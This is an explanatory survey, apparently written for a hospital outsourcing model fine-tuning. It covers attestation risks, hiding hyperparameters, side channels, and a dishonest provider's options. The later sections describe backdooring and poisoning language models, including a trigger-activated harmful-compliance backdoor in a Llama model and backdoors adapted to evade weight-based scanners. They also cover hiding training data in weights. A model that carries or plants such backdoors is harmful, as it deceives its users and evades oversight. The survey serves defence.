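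Outside experts have tried to infer what is affected from an advisory that the US National Security Agency published three days earlier. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the agency told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. RSA, an older kind of cryptography, and P-384 might be fine for now.

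Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA before the discovery. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the makers of Chrome and Firefox have since announced moves away from P-256, which suggests that they know of a problem. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

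This matters for attestation because the main systems all use elliptic curves. In the formats published by 2025, Intel's attestations for SGX and TDX use P-256, and those for AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPUs use P-384. Intel's attestations are the most exposed if Valsorda is right, but all of them may be exposed if Cloudflare's warning is right. Nobody has publicly shown that either kind can be forged this way, and the cost of an attack is unknown.

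A weak signature would be hard to replace in servers already running. Garrett notes that many older security chips support only P-256 and one size of RSA key. Intel (2026) says its platforms are ready for quantum-resistant cryptography, but a client would still need to check which signature its provider's servers use.

A provider that owns the server may not bother to break the signature, because an interposer costs less than $200. The signature weakness would matter more to people without physical access to the server. For example, a contractor that rents protected machines from a cloud company could forge an attestation and receive the hospital's data key without the cloud company's help.

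A forged attestation is useful only if the attacker has it when the hospital is about to release the key. But an attacker could record the encrypted data key today, then decrypt it and the letters later. Valsorda therefore advises first switching connections to the quantum-resistant ML-KEM. The hospital would need the same protection in step 5, when it encrypts the data key for the virtual machine.

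## Can hyperparameters and model design be hidden from the provider?

Most of the methods so far aim to protect the hospital's letters. The hospital may also want to keep its training settings private, because finding one good value can take many failed runs. A network's design can be worth even more. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) notes that the design often has high commercial value and takes a lot of time and computing power to find. A provider that sees the chosen settings and design could use them for the hospital's competitors without repeating the experiments.

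A company that spent months designing its own network has much more to hide in its hyperparameters and model design than a hospital that tunes a public model with standard LoRA settings.

Researchers have studied how to hide hyperparameters and model design far less than how to keep data private. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) was the first systematic study of hyperparameter theft. It covered only one type of hyperparameter and left the learning rate, batch size and network design to future work. There seems to be no published test of how well a client can hide a full set of training settings from the provider that runs the job.

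### What the provider can see

In an ordinary job, the provider sees every setting, including the values that failed if the client runs its experiments there too.

Encrypting the data hides little about the hyperparameters or model design. To run FELID, the provider has to know the shape of every matrix it multiplies, which reveals the sizes of the layers, the LoRA matrices and the batch. It can also count and time the training steps. The learning rate is easier to hide, because the client could send it encrypted, which would add one more encrypted multiplication. In Zama's protocol, the learning rate never leaves the client.

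Secure hardware can hide more, but only if the client keeps settings such as the learning rate out of the unencrypted disk image, which the provider can read. The hospital can put its settings in the encrypted file with the letters, and put only a commitment to them, with a random number mixed in, in the image. The training program can then check that the two match before it starts. It still needs the encrypted file because it can't recover the settings from the commitment.

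| Setting | Ordinary job | Encrypted data | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, penalty | Visible | Hidden if the client encrypts them | Hidden if the client encrypts them |
| Batch size | Visible | Visible | Provider may infer it from timing |
| Number of steps | Visible | Visible | Provider can probably count them |
| Number and size of layers | Visible | Visible | Provider may infer them from timing and memory traffic |

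### Calculating a hidden penalty

Even a setting that the client never sends can leave a trace in the finished model. Wang and Gong studied the regularisation strength, written λ. Many simple methods choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w) + \lambda R(w)$$

where $L$ measures the error on the training data and $R$ is the penalty, often the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Anyone who knows the data, the method and the final weights can calculate everything in that equation except λ, and then solve for it.

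Ridge regression, which fits a straight line with a penalty on squared weights, gives a small example. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the right answers are 2 and 3, the model multiplies each input by one weight, and λ is 1. Training minimises

$$(2 - w)^2 + (3 - 2w)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

The gradient is $10w - 16 + 2\lambda w$. With λ = 1, it is zero when $w$ = 16/12, or 8/6. Now suppose the provider has the two examples and the weight 8/6, but not λ. It sets the same gradient to zero and gets

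$$\lambda = \frac{16 - 10w}{2w} = \frac{8}{w} - 5 = 6 - 5 = 1$$

A model with 500 weights gives 500 such equations for the same unknown. Real training leaves small errors in each, so Wang and Gong take the value of λ that fits them all best. If $b$ lists the gradients of the error and $a$ those of the penalty, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a^{\top}b}{a^{\top}a}$$

The attack was tested on a laptop, using six public datasets and penalties from 0.001 to 1,000. For the regression methods, its estimates were off by less than 0.01%. It also worked on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and on three-layer neural networks.

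Anyone who holds both the data and the final weights can often compute the penalty λ that the client tried to hide. Encrypting λ alone therefore achieves little, and the client also has to hide the data or the weights.

The method is much less useful against deep networks. Their training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, partly to keep the model from memorising its examples. If training in the ridge example had stopped at 1.5, the formula would give a penalty of 0.33 instead of 1. Wang and Gong also point out that modern image networks often replace the penalty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The attacker also has to know which training method the client used, since two methods with different penalties can produce the same weights.

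This method also can't recover the learning rate, which doesn't appear in the equation. In the ridge example, learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1 both lead to 8/6.

A provider that can read the weights during training can infer hyperparameters without the final equation. In the first example of a training step, the gradient was −2 and the weight moved from 2 to 2.2, so the learning rate must have been 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. AdamW makes this even easier at the start, because its first step moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.

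### Clues from timing and memory traffic

A provider that can't read the weights can still narrow down the model's design from running times and memory traffic, because larger layers take longer to compute and move more data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes an attack on an image-recognition chip whose memory was fully encrypted. Each layer wrote its output to memory and the next layer read it back, which showed where one layer ended and another began. The sizes of the data blocks and the running times then ruled out most designs, leaving 24 candidates for AlexNet, a well-known image network.

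*Cache Telepathy* describes a similar attack by a program that shares a processor with the model. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attack cut the number of possible designs for another image network, VGG-16, from about five trillion to 16. The attack in *DeepTheft* (2023) used power consumption instead and identified the settings of individual layers almost perfectly.

Those attacks observed finished models in use. Training gives an observer more data because it lasts longer and repeats the same sequence of layers. According to *Time Will Tell* (2024), an earlier attack, Leaky DNN, targeted training for this reason. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a program on one GPU monitored the memory cache of another that was training a small network to read digits. In this preliminary test, it detected more cache activity when the network's middle layer was larger.

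There is less evidence on language models. In July 2026 Mohammadi and colleagues described transformers, the type of network behind language models, as largely unexplored. In October 2026 *PAGE404* reported that one customer could identify the architecture of another customer's language model on a GPU divided into parts that were supposed to be isolated.

Many of these spies were other customers, but the provider already has access to the machine and can also watch the network. *LLMPrism* (2025), a tool for finding faults on rented training platforms, uses network traffic to work out which GPUs belong to the same job, since GPUs in different jobs don't communicate. On a protected GPU, encryption hides the content of the traffic. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) say in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this makes it harder to reconstruct a model by tapping the connections, as earlier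 researchers had done. But timing can still reveal a lot. In *Telekine*, researchers sorted photographs into the right categories using only the timing of GPU operations.

The provider could roughly estimate the batch size from the time each training step takes. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 8 billion weights needs 48 billion operations per token. If the GPU does 200 trillion operations a second and each step lasts 1.9 seconds, the batch holds about 7,900 tokens, or 16 letters of 500 tokens. The provider would have to guess the model's size and the GPU's real speed, but it may know both if the client uses a popular public model.

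Timing gives away much less about the learning rate or the penalty. Multiplying by 0.001 takes as long as multiplying by 0.01.

### Hiding a network inside a larger one

*Amalgam* (Taki and Mastorakis, 2024) describes a program meant to hide both the network's design and the data without encryption or special hardware. The program runs on the client's computer, where it inserts fake pixels or tokens into every example and surrounds the real network with fake branches. The provider trains the combined network with ordinary software. The client then copies out the real network, which works on normal data.

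Suppose the hospital wants to train on "patient takes metformin daily". Amalgam might send "patient river takes metformin seven daily". The real branch skips the second and fifth words, while a fake branch might read "river takes seven daily". Results can pass from the real branch to the fake ones but not back, so the real branch learns what it would have learned alone. In the tests, the extracted models were about as accurate as models trained normally.

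The overhead depends on the type of network and on how much fake material the client adds. Adding 100% to a text doubles its length, so half of the tokens are fake. Adding 100% to an image doubles both its width and its height, so three quarters of the pixels are fake.

| Model | Training time without Amalgam, seconds | With 25% added | With 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, text | 376 | 405 | 520 |
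| ResNet-18, small photographs | 1,359 | 2,756 | 3,474 |
| VGG16, small photographs | 1,708 | 4,814 | 12,081 |

Even the slowest of these, at about seven times the normal training time, is far faster than homomorphic encryption. On a simple digit-reading network, Amalgam took about four times as long as normal training, while a system based on homomorphic encryption took more than 13,000 times as long.

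The evidence for Amalgam's security is much weaker. Taki and Mastorakis calculated that a provider would have to search an enormous number of pixel combinations. They also tried and failed to rebuild images from the gradients, to remove the fake pixels with two noise-removal networks, and to find the real branch with a tool that estimates how much each pixel affects the output.

But a provider may not have to search through combinations of pixels or words. The model it receives has to include the list of words each branch skips, because the provider runs the layers that skip the fake words. With three branches, it could write out three versions of each letter and see which one makes sense. It could also look for a branch that takes nothing from the others. Taki and Mastorakis don't report testing either approach. Their formula for privacy loss, $1/(1+\alpha)$ for an added amount $\alpha$,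 only describes how diluted the real material is, so it doesn't show whether these approaches would work.

Amalgam also leaves the learning rate and the batches in plain view, since the provider's training program takes them as ordinary inputs.

### Padding and decoy runs

A client that uses encryption or secure hardware can add useless work to obscure its hyperparameters from the provider. If it trains on 16 letters at a time, it could add 16 blank ones to make the batch size look like 32, which would roughly double the computation. To hide the number of training steps, it could order 10,000, receive encrypted checkpoints along the way, and secretly keep the one from step 6,000. That would take two thirds more computation than stopping at step 6,000.

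Padding can prevent a particular kind of leak. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found that a customer on one GPU could estimate the length of a language model's answers on another, because both GPUs used the same main memory. When the researchers evened out how much memory the model accessed, the customer's estimates were no better than guesses. They tested models that were answering questions, not training, and the provider can watch many other signals. Mohammadi and colleagues list dummy operations among the known defences but warn that they require a lot of computation.

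The client could go further and hide the real run among four decoys, ordering five complete runs with different settings and using only one of the resulting models. This costs five times as much, and at best reduces the provider's chance of picking the right settings to one in five. If the provider can read the data and the weights, it can test all five models to find the best, and it also learns four sets of settings that work less well. If the provider also hosts the finished model, it will see which one the client uses.

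No study seems to have tested whether decoy runs can hide training settings, and the closest evidence is discouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) disguised training as the running of finished models. This cut training speed by 28% to 69%, but their best detector still recognised the training from its power use at least 98% of the time.

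### Experimenting in-house

The client can avoid much of this trouble by running its experiments on a small model of its own and sending the provider only the final values. The provider still sees those values, but not the failed runs or how the client made its choice.

This would take the hospital little computing time. A model with a billion weights needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations to train on 1,000 letters of 500 tokens each. A graphics card that does ten trillion operations a second would take five minutes, so the hospital could try 20 combinations in under two hours.

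Wang and Gong have some encouraging evidence that, for simple models, settings that work on a small scale also work on a large one. They chose the penalty using 3% of one dataset and 1% of another, then trained on all the data. The models were almost exactly as good as those whose penalty was chosen using the full dataset, and the whole process was about 8 times faster for the first dataset and 15 times faster for the second.

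They used smaller datasets, though, not smaller models. The best learning rate often changes with model size, so the hospital might have to send two or three candidates and let the provider try each on the full-size model. This would reveal a little more, but most of the hospital's experiments would stay private.

### When the provider hides its recipe

Many fine-tuning services instead hide their own training recipe from the client. Wang and Gong mainly had this situation in mind. A client could pay the service to find good settings on a small sample. The client could then calculate the penalty from the resulting model and use it to train on the full data without paying for another search.

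They tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using an outside tuning tool, SigOpt, to choose the penalty. The service didn't reveal the model's weights, so they first worked these out from its responses to 200 queries. The whole process cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 for a search on all the training data, and its accuracy was within 1% of the full search's.

A service can make hyperparameters harder to estimate by rounding the weights before it shares them. If the ridge weight of 1.333 becomes 1.3, the estimated penalty changes from 1 to 1.15. In Wang and Gong's tests, rounding to one decimal place reduced performance by less than 2%, but estimates for LASSO, a common regression method, were still within about 0.1% of the true values. Rounding doesn't help a client hide its settings from the provider, because a provider that can read the weights during training already has the unrounded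 ones.

If the provider keeps the training recipe secret, cheating is also harder to detect, because the client needs the learning rate, the batch size and the order of the examples to repeat part of a training run. Jin and colleagues designed an auditing system that lets a client check the tuning of a model it can't see, but they assume that the client chose the hyperparameters. Without an agreed recipe, a client that expected 10,000 steps can't show that the provider breached the contract by running only 3,000.

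The provider could commit to its training recipe before training and have a protected processor confirm that it followed the recipe. The client would then know that the provider hadn't changed the recipe during training, but not whether the recipe was good.

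## What can a dishonest provider do to the model?

A provider that bills for 10,000 training steps and runs only 3,000 avoids most of the cost. Models usually improve quickly at first and slowly later, so the result may still be fairly good. The provider could also train a smaller model than the client ordered. Training computation is proportional to the number of weights, so a model with 3 billion weights takes three eighths as much as one with 8 billion on the same data. A client that receives the weights can count them, so this substitution is more of a risk when the provider keeps the model.

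The client's usual protection is to test the model on examples it held back. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a client that accepts a model only if its accuracy on these examples reaches a target, which might come from the contract or from a simpler model the client trained itself. A lazy provider can stop training as soon as it expects the model to pass. If the hospital asks for 85% and full training would have reached 90%, the hospital unknowingly loses five percentage points of accuracy.

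A provider has to cheat extensively to save much money, because skipping 1% of the training steps saves only 1% of the cost. A provider with another motive may need to change very little.

### Sabotage by reordering the data

A rival might pay one of the provider's employees to spoil the hospital's model. The employee could do this without altering any training examples, by changing their order. Training programs normally shuffle the examples so that the quirks of one batch tend to cancel out those of the next. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues arranged training examples by difficulty instead.

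An image classifier trained with normal shuffling reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rearranging the images among the batches reduced its accuracy to between 26% and 31%, while keeping each batch intact and changing only the order of the batches reduced it to between 78% and 80%. A classifier for news articles was less affected. Rearranging the articles reduced its accuracy from 90.9% to between 56.5% and 89.2%, depending on the arrangement, and reordering whole batches made almost no difference.

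The hospital would catch a collapse to 30% when it tested the model, but it would still have lost time and money. Milder sabotage is harder to notice. In another experiment, the researchers interfered only with the tenth pass over the data, and after the hundredth pass the model was still about three percentage points less accurate, a loss the client would probably blame on its data.

### Backdoors that pass the client's test

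An employee of the provider might train the model to recommend a certain drug in the hospital's letters whenever the notes contain a certain phrase. The model would write normal letters for all other patients, so a test on held-back notes could reveal the tampering only if one of them contained the phrase.

Gu and colleagues first demonstrated backdoors in outsourced training. They copied some training images, gave each copy a small mark and a wrong label, and trained a standard network on the originals and copies together. In one experiment, the mark was meant to make the network read each handwritten digit as the next one up. In another, it was meant to make the network read American stop signs as speed-limit signs.

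| Images and mark | Accuracy of honest network, unmarked images | Accuracy of backdoored network, unmarked images | Marked images that triggered the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, bright spot in a corner | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Road signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Road signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Road signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

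The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Retraining weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. When the researchers retrained a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of unmarked signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network that had no backdoor before retraining. On marked signs, it was right only 61.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

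### How small a change is enough?

A few hundred bad documents can corrupt a language model, even though it trains on a vast amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

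The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, so the hospital can't assume that a larger set of letters would dilute an attack. More training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors, but slowly.

A provider may not need to add marked images to the training data to create a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues created backdoors by choosing ordinary images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of marked images. Their best version, with a trigger that covered 30% of the picture, worked on 91% of marked images on average, although the results varied widely. Another trigger of the same size, a pattern of white lines, worked on 34% at best. In the final stage of the attack, most models needed only three to five batches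 of the chosen images.

Even if the hospital has a commitment to its letters and can confirm that the provider used exactly those, it would still have to check that the provider didn't choose their order. The hospital could also easily miss a few altered training steps, since repeating a random 1% of 10,000 steps would miss all five altered ones about 95% of the time.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

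If the hospital can't watch every step, it could examine the finished model. A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack has the suspect model generate text freely and searches the output for possible triggers. This relies on models tending to memorise unusual training examples.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those backdoors all produced a fixed output. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies. This is a good result for a tool that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. But 13 clean models is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 1 in 18 chance of correctly clearing all of them.

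Some triggers are properties of the input rather than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model, as Microsoft's method would, and only one was related to the backdoor. A trigger for the hospital's model could be equally vague, such as any note about an elderly patient with private insurance. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered only by the input's length, and another scanner, BAIT, missed them.

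Scanners also do worse against attackers who know about them. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) inspects the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but for none of the 16 made by an attacker who had adapted to the method. The attacker could hide the trigger without making the backdoor less effective.

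The hospital could instead screen each note as it comes in. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a program that looks for unusual spikes of activity inside the LoRA matrices. In tests with five published kinds of backdoor, it rejected 98.5% of inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. If the hospital wrote 20,000 letters a year, doctors would have to write about 680 of them by hand because the program had rejected harmless notes, which might be acceptable. The hospital would need to run the model itself to use this method.

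Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a theoretical reason for optimism when the provider can influence the model only through the labels of planted examples. Training must then learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it the same way. However, the hospital probably wouldn't have any inputs with the trigger until after an attack. The theorem also doesn't cover a provider that edits the weights or chooses the random numbers used in training, and an outside contractor can do both.

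### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest provider can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test. Their example is a bank that outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The provider could secretly offer applicants a paid service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves the loan.

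Here, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to make a small change to any input that reverses the classifier's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms that can also examine every weight and the training data.

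The first theorem is that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training method if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The provider adds a part to the model that treats some minor details of each input as a digital signature. A valid signature reverses the model's decision, but nobody can produce one without the secret key. A tester could therefore try inputs for years without finding one that triggers the backdoor. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce a valid one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this kind of backdoor works on image classifiers, although checking the signatures takes a lot of computation.

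The second theorem is about white-box undetectability, and covers a method called random Fourier features. The model has one hidden layer, and its decision is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The numbers in each $g_i$ are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest provider can run exactly the agreed program on the agreed data, but choose the $g_i$ so that for some secret list of numbers $s$, every $g_i \cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign.

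For example, suppose a model has two cosines with values 0.81 and −0.31 and weights 2 and 1. The total is 1.31, so the bank approves the loan. Adding $s$ flips the sign of both cosines, so the total becomes −1.31 and the bank refuses the loan. The provider can turn a refusal into an approval in the same way.

A tester could find the backdoor only by noticing that the $g_i$ have this hidden pattern. Telling such lists from ordinary random ones is a version of the learning-with-errors problem, on which homomorphic encryption is based. The proof shows that anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could use it to solve that problem, and therefore hard problems on arbitrary lattices. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve those problems, and the recent attack on lattices relies on extra structure that these lattices don't need to have.

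A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many random measurements.

A provider can plant a backdoor in the model by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. This is especially worrying for outsourcing because even a perfect proof that the provider ran the right program on the right data wouldn't rule out the backdoor. The client would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the provider generated them fairly.

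### How far do the proofs reach?

The white-box theorems apply only to models with a single hidden layer that stays random, unlike practical language models. The key may also be less useful than it seems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that for the random Fourier version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor.

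The paper's own construction avoids this weakness and works on deep networks. It requires a frozen random first layer that compresses the input, and it limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart. The backdoor key lets the provider change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, so a very different X-ray could get nearly the same result.

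Other researchers have tried to cover the networks people actually use:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to general networks, including language models. But it requires honest providers to scramble their models too, with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.
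- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers. These worked on over 93% of marked CIFAR-10 images, and three detectors did little better than guessing. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard.
- Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, built a similar backdoor for image classifiers, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

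Eggen and colleagues also dispute the proof by Choudhary and colleagues. The proof shows that a tester can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to its weights. Honest training doesn't add that noise, so a tester might be able to detect the noise itself. Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that a noisy model that gives the same answers is still clean and that a fair detector shouldn't reject it. A suspicious hospital might still want to reject it if the contract didn't mention adding noise.

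Nobody seems to have proved that a provider can hide a backdoor this well in a language model trained in the usual way. The failures of current scanners give the hospital a more immediate reason to worry.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a client could remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

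Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input plus one, and the provider has corrupted the model's answer for the input 10. The client asks about 4 and 7 instead and gets 13 and 22. The straight line through these points gives 31 at 10, which is the correct answer. The client repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't affect the result. The provider can't corrupt most of the answers, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

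When the model has many input variables, the client picks two random points on a line through the input it cares about, and each point on its own must look like a typical input. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, and the client needs no new labelled examples. Training a replacement from scratch would need at least roughly as many examples as there are variables.

The method works only if the model is accurate on average, which the client can check. The client also has to know how typical inputs are distributed, and the true answers have to follow a simple rule. The proofs cover straight-line rules, polynomials, and a class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. The method also loses precision. For a model with 100 inputs, guaranteeing answers within 1 unit would require both the model and the true answers to be within 0.0005 of a straight-line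 rule for most inputs. A later version loses less precision if the true answers deviate from the rule only by harmless random noise.

A formula for drug doses might meet these conditions, but letters to family doctors don't, because no known rule lets the hospital work out the right letter for one patient from the letters for two others.

The client could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it, but a provider that knows about the defence can design a trigger that needs a larger change. Further training may not help either, because the same paper proves that a provider can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The client would notice, though, that the extra training had no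 effect.

Results in practice are better for some language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, a form of further training, improved the removal of backdoors without any knowledge of the trigger. The experiment was on particular models, so it doesn't guarantee that the hospital's model would be clean.

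### Hiding the client's data in the model

A provider may be more interested in the training data than in what the model does. In an ordinary job, it can copy the data. If encryption or secure hardware prevents that, the provider's own training code could still hide the data in the model's weights. DLBox was designed to counter this threat.

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed that training code that could not communicate with the outside could still hide training data in the model. About 20 of the 32 bits in each weight could usually change without much effect on accuracy. In one case, they stored 70% of a text classifier's training documents, compressed and encrypted, in these spare bits. The classifier was as accurate as before, and anyone with the decryption key could recover those documents perfectly.

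LoRA matrices are small, but they could still hold a lot of text. The pair of thin matrices in the earlier example has 65,536 numbers, so using 20 spare bits in each number would store about 160 kilobytes. If a letter compresses to one kilobyte, one pair would hold 160 letters, and 100 such pairs would hold about 16,000 of the hospital's 20,000 letters. Many models use 16-bit weights, which would leave much less room.

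The provider doesn't necessarily need the weights to recover training data. Song and colleagues trained a model to judge whether a face was male or female, and added meaningless images to the training set with labels that encoded some of the training photographs. They then queried the finished model with the same images and recovered 17 complete faces, one bit per answer. The model's accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

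A client can destroy anything stored in the spare bits by replacing them with random ones, which doesn't affect accuracy. Data hidden elsewhere is harder to remove. Two of the methods gave the weights an unusual distribution, but a client would notice only if they knew what a normal one looks like. The method that recovered the faces left no visible sign in the weights. Song and colleagues advise clients to insist on seeing the training code, but warn that this may not be enough, because malicious code can look very similar to standard techniques. Chiron and DLBox don't depend on clients inspecting the code.

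## Can the client catch cheating by repeating part of the training?

Tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor, so the client may want to check the training itself. With the same weights, examples and settings, a training step should give almost the same result every time. In replay verification, a checker repeats some of the steps and compares its results with the provider's. For the hospital's 10,000-step job, it would go roughly like this:

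1. The hospital fixes the starting model, the letters and their order, the hyperparameters, and the seed from which the training program generates its random numbers.
2. The provider trains and regularly saves a checkpoint, including the optimizer's running averages.
3. It hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the list of hashes, and sends the result to the hospital as a commitment to the whole run.
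4. The hospital picks some stretches of training at random.
5. The provider hands over the checkpoints at the start and end of each stretch. The checker confirms that they match the commitment, repeats the steps in between, and compares its final weights with the provider's.

The hospital has to set the order of the letters, because a provider that chose the order could carry out a data-ordering attack and still pass every check. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out two other problems in *SciCheck*, a replay system for scientific research. If the checker announces during training which stretches it will repeat, the provider can stop working after the last one. The checker must also confirm that each stretch starts where the previous one ended, and that the last checkpoint is the delivered model. Otherwise the provider could commit to an honest run and deliver a different model.

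### What are the odds?

If a provider fakes a share $s$ of the steps and the checker repeats $k$ steps at random, the chance of catching it is about

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

A provider that skips 10% of the steps has a 90% chance of passing each check. Its chance of passing 30 checks is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so the hospital would catch it about 96% of the time. The hospital is much less likely to catch a provider that alters only a few steps.

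| Altered steps out of 10,000 | 30 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 14% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |

If the trainer alters a single step, the chance of catching it equals the share of the training that the checker repeats. To be 95% sure of catching it, the checker would have to repeat 95% of the run. Altering a few batches can be enough to plant a backdoor, so spot checks are much better at catching a trainer who skips much of the work than one who sabotages the model.

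Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks. The cheating trainer ran 90% of the steps honestly and faked the rest, and the checker repeated ten stretches of 50 steps each. The formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs should pass. Between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the network, mostly because none of the ten stretches fell in the faked part.

They also tried to spot the faked runs from statistics that the trainer reported at every step, such as the size of the gradient. This would take less computation than repeating steps. But the cheating trainer had copied its statistics from the honest part of the run and added a little noise, and the detectors did barely better than guessing.

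A contract can partly make up for poor odds with a penalty. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, have the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails a check. Honesty pays better than cheating if the deposit exceeds

$$\frac{c + (1-p)\,v}{p - f} - r$$

Here $c$ is the cost that cheating saves, $v$ is any outside reward for it, $p$ is the chance of detection, $f$ is the chance that an honest provider fails by mistake, and $r$ is the fee for the job. Suppose the fee is $500 and $f$ is 0.5%. If a lazy provider would save $50 by cheating and has a 96% chance of being caught, no deposit is needed, because the risk of losing the fee is enough to deter it. But if a rival offers the provider $1,000 to plant a backdoor, and the chance of detection is 5%, the deposit has to be more than $20,600. The hospital would also have to guess how much a rival might pay.

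### Proof-of-Learning

An honest replay often differs slightly from the original, so the checker has to decide how much difference to accept. In Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer records its checkpoints and which examples it used between them. The checker repeats part of the run and accepts it if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the recorded ones. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the checker picks the stretches where the weights moved furthest, on the assumption that honest updates tend to be small.

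Thudi and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated attacks in which a trainer forges these records. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes this weakness to the allowance for numerical error. According to Nguyen and colleagues, forging the records can also take less work than training honestly.

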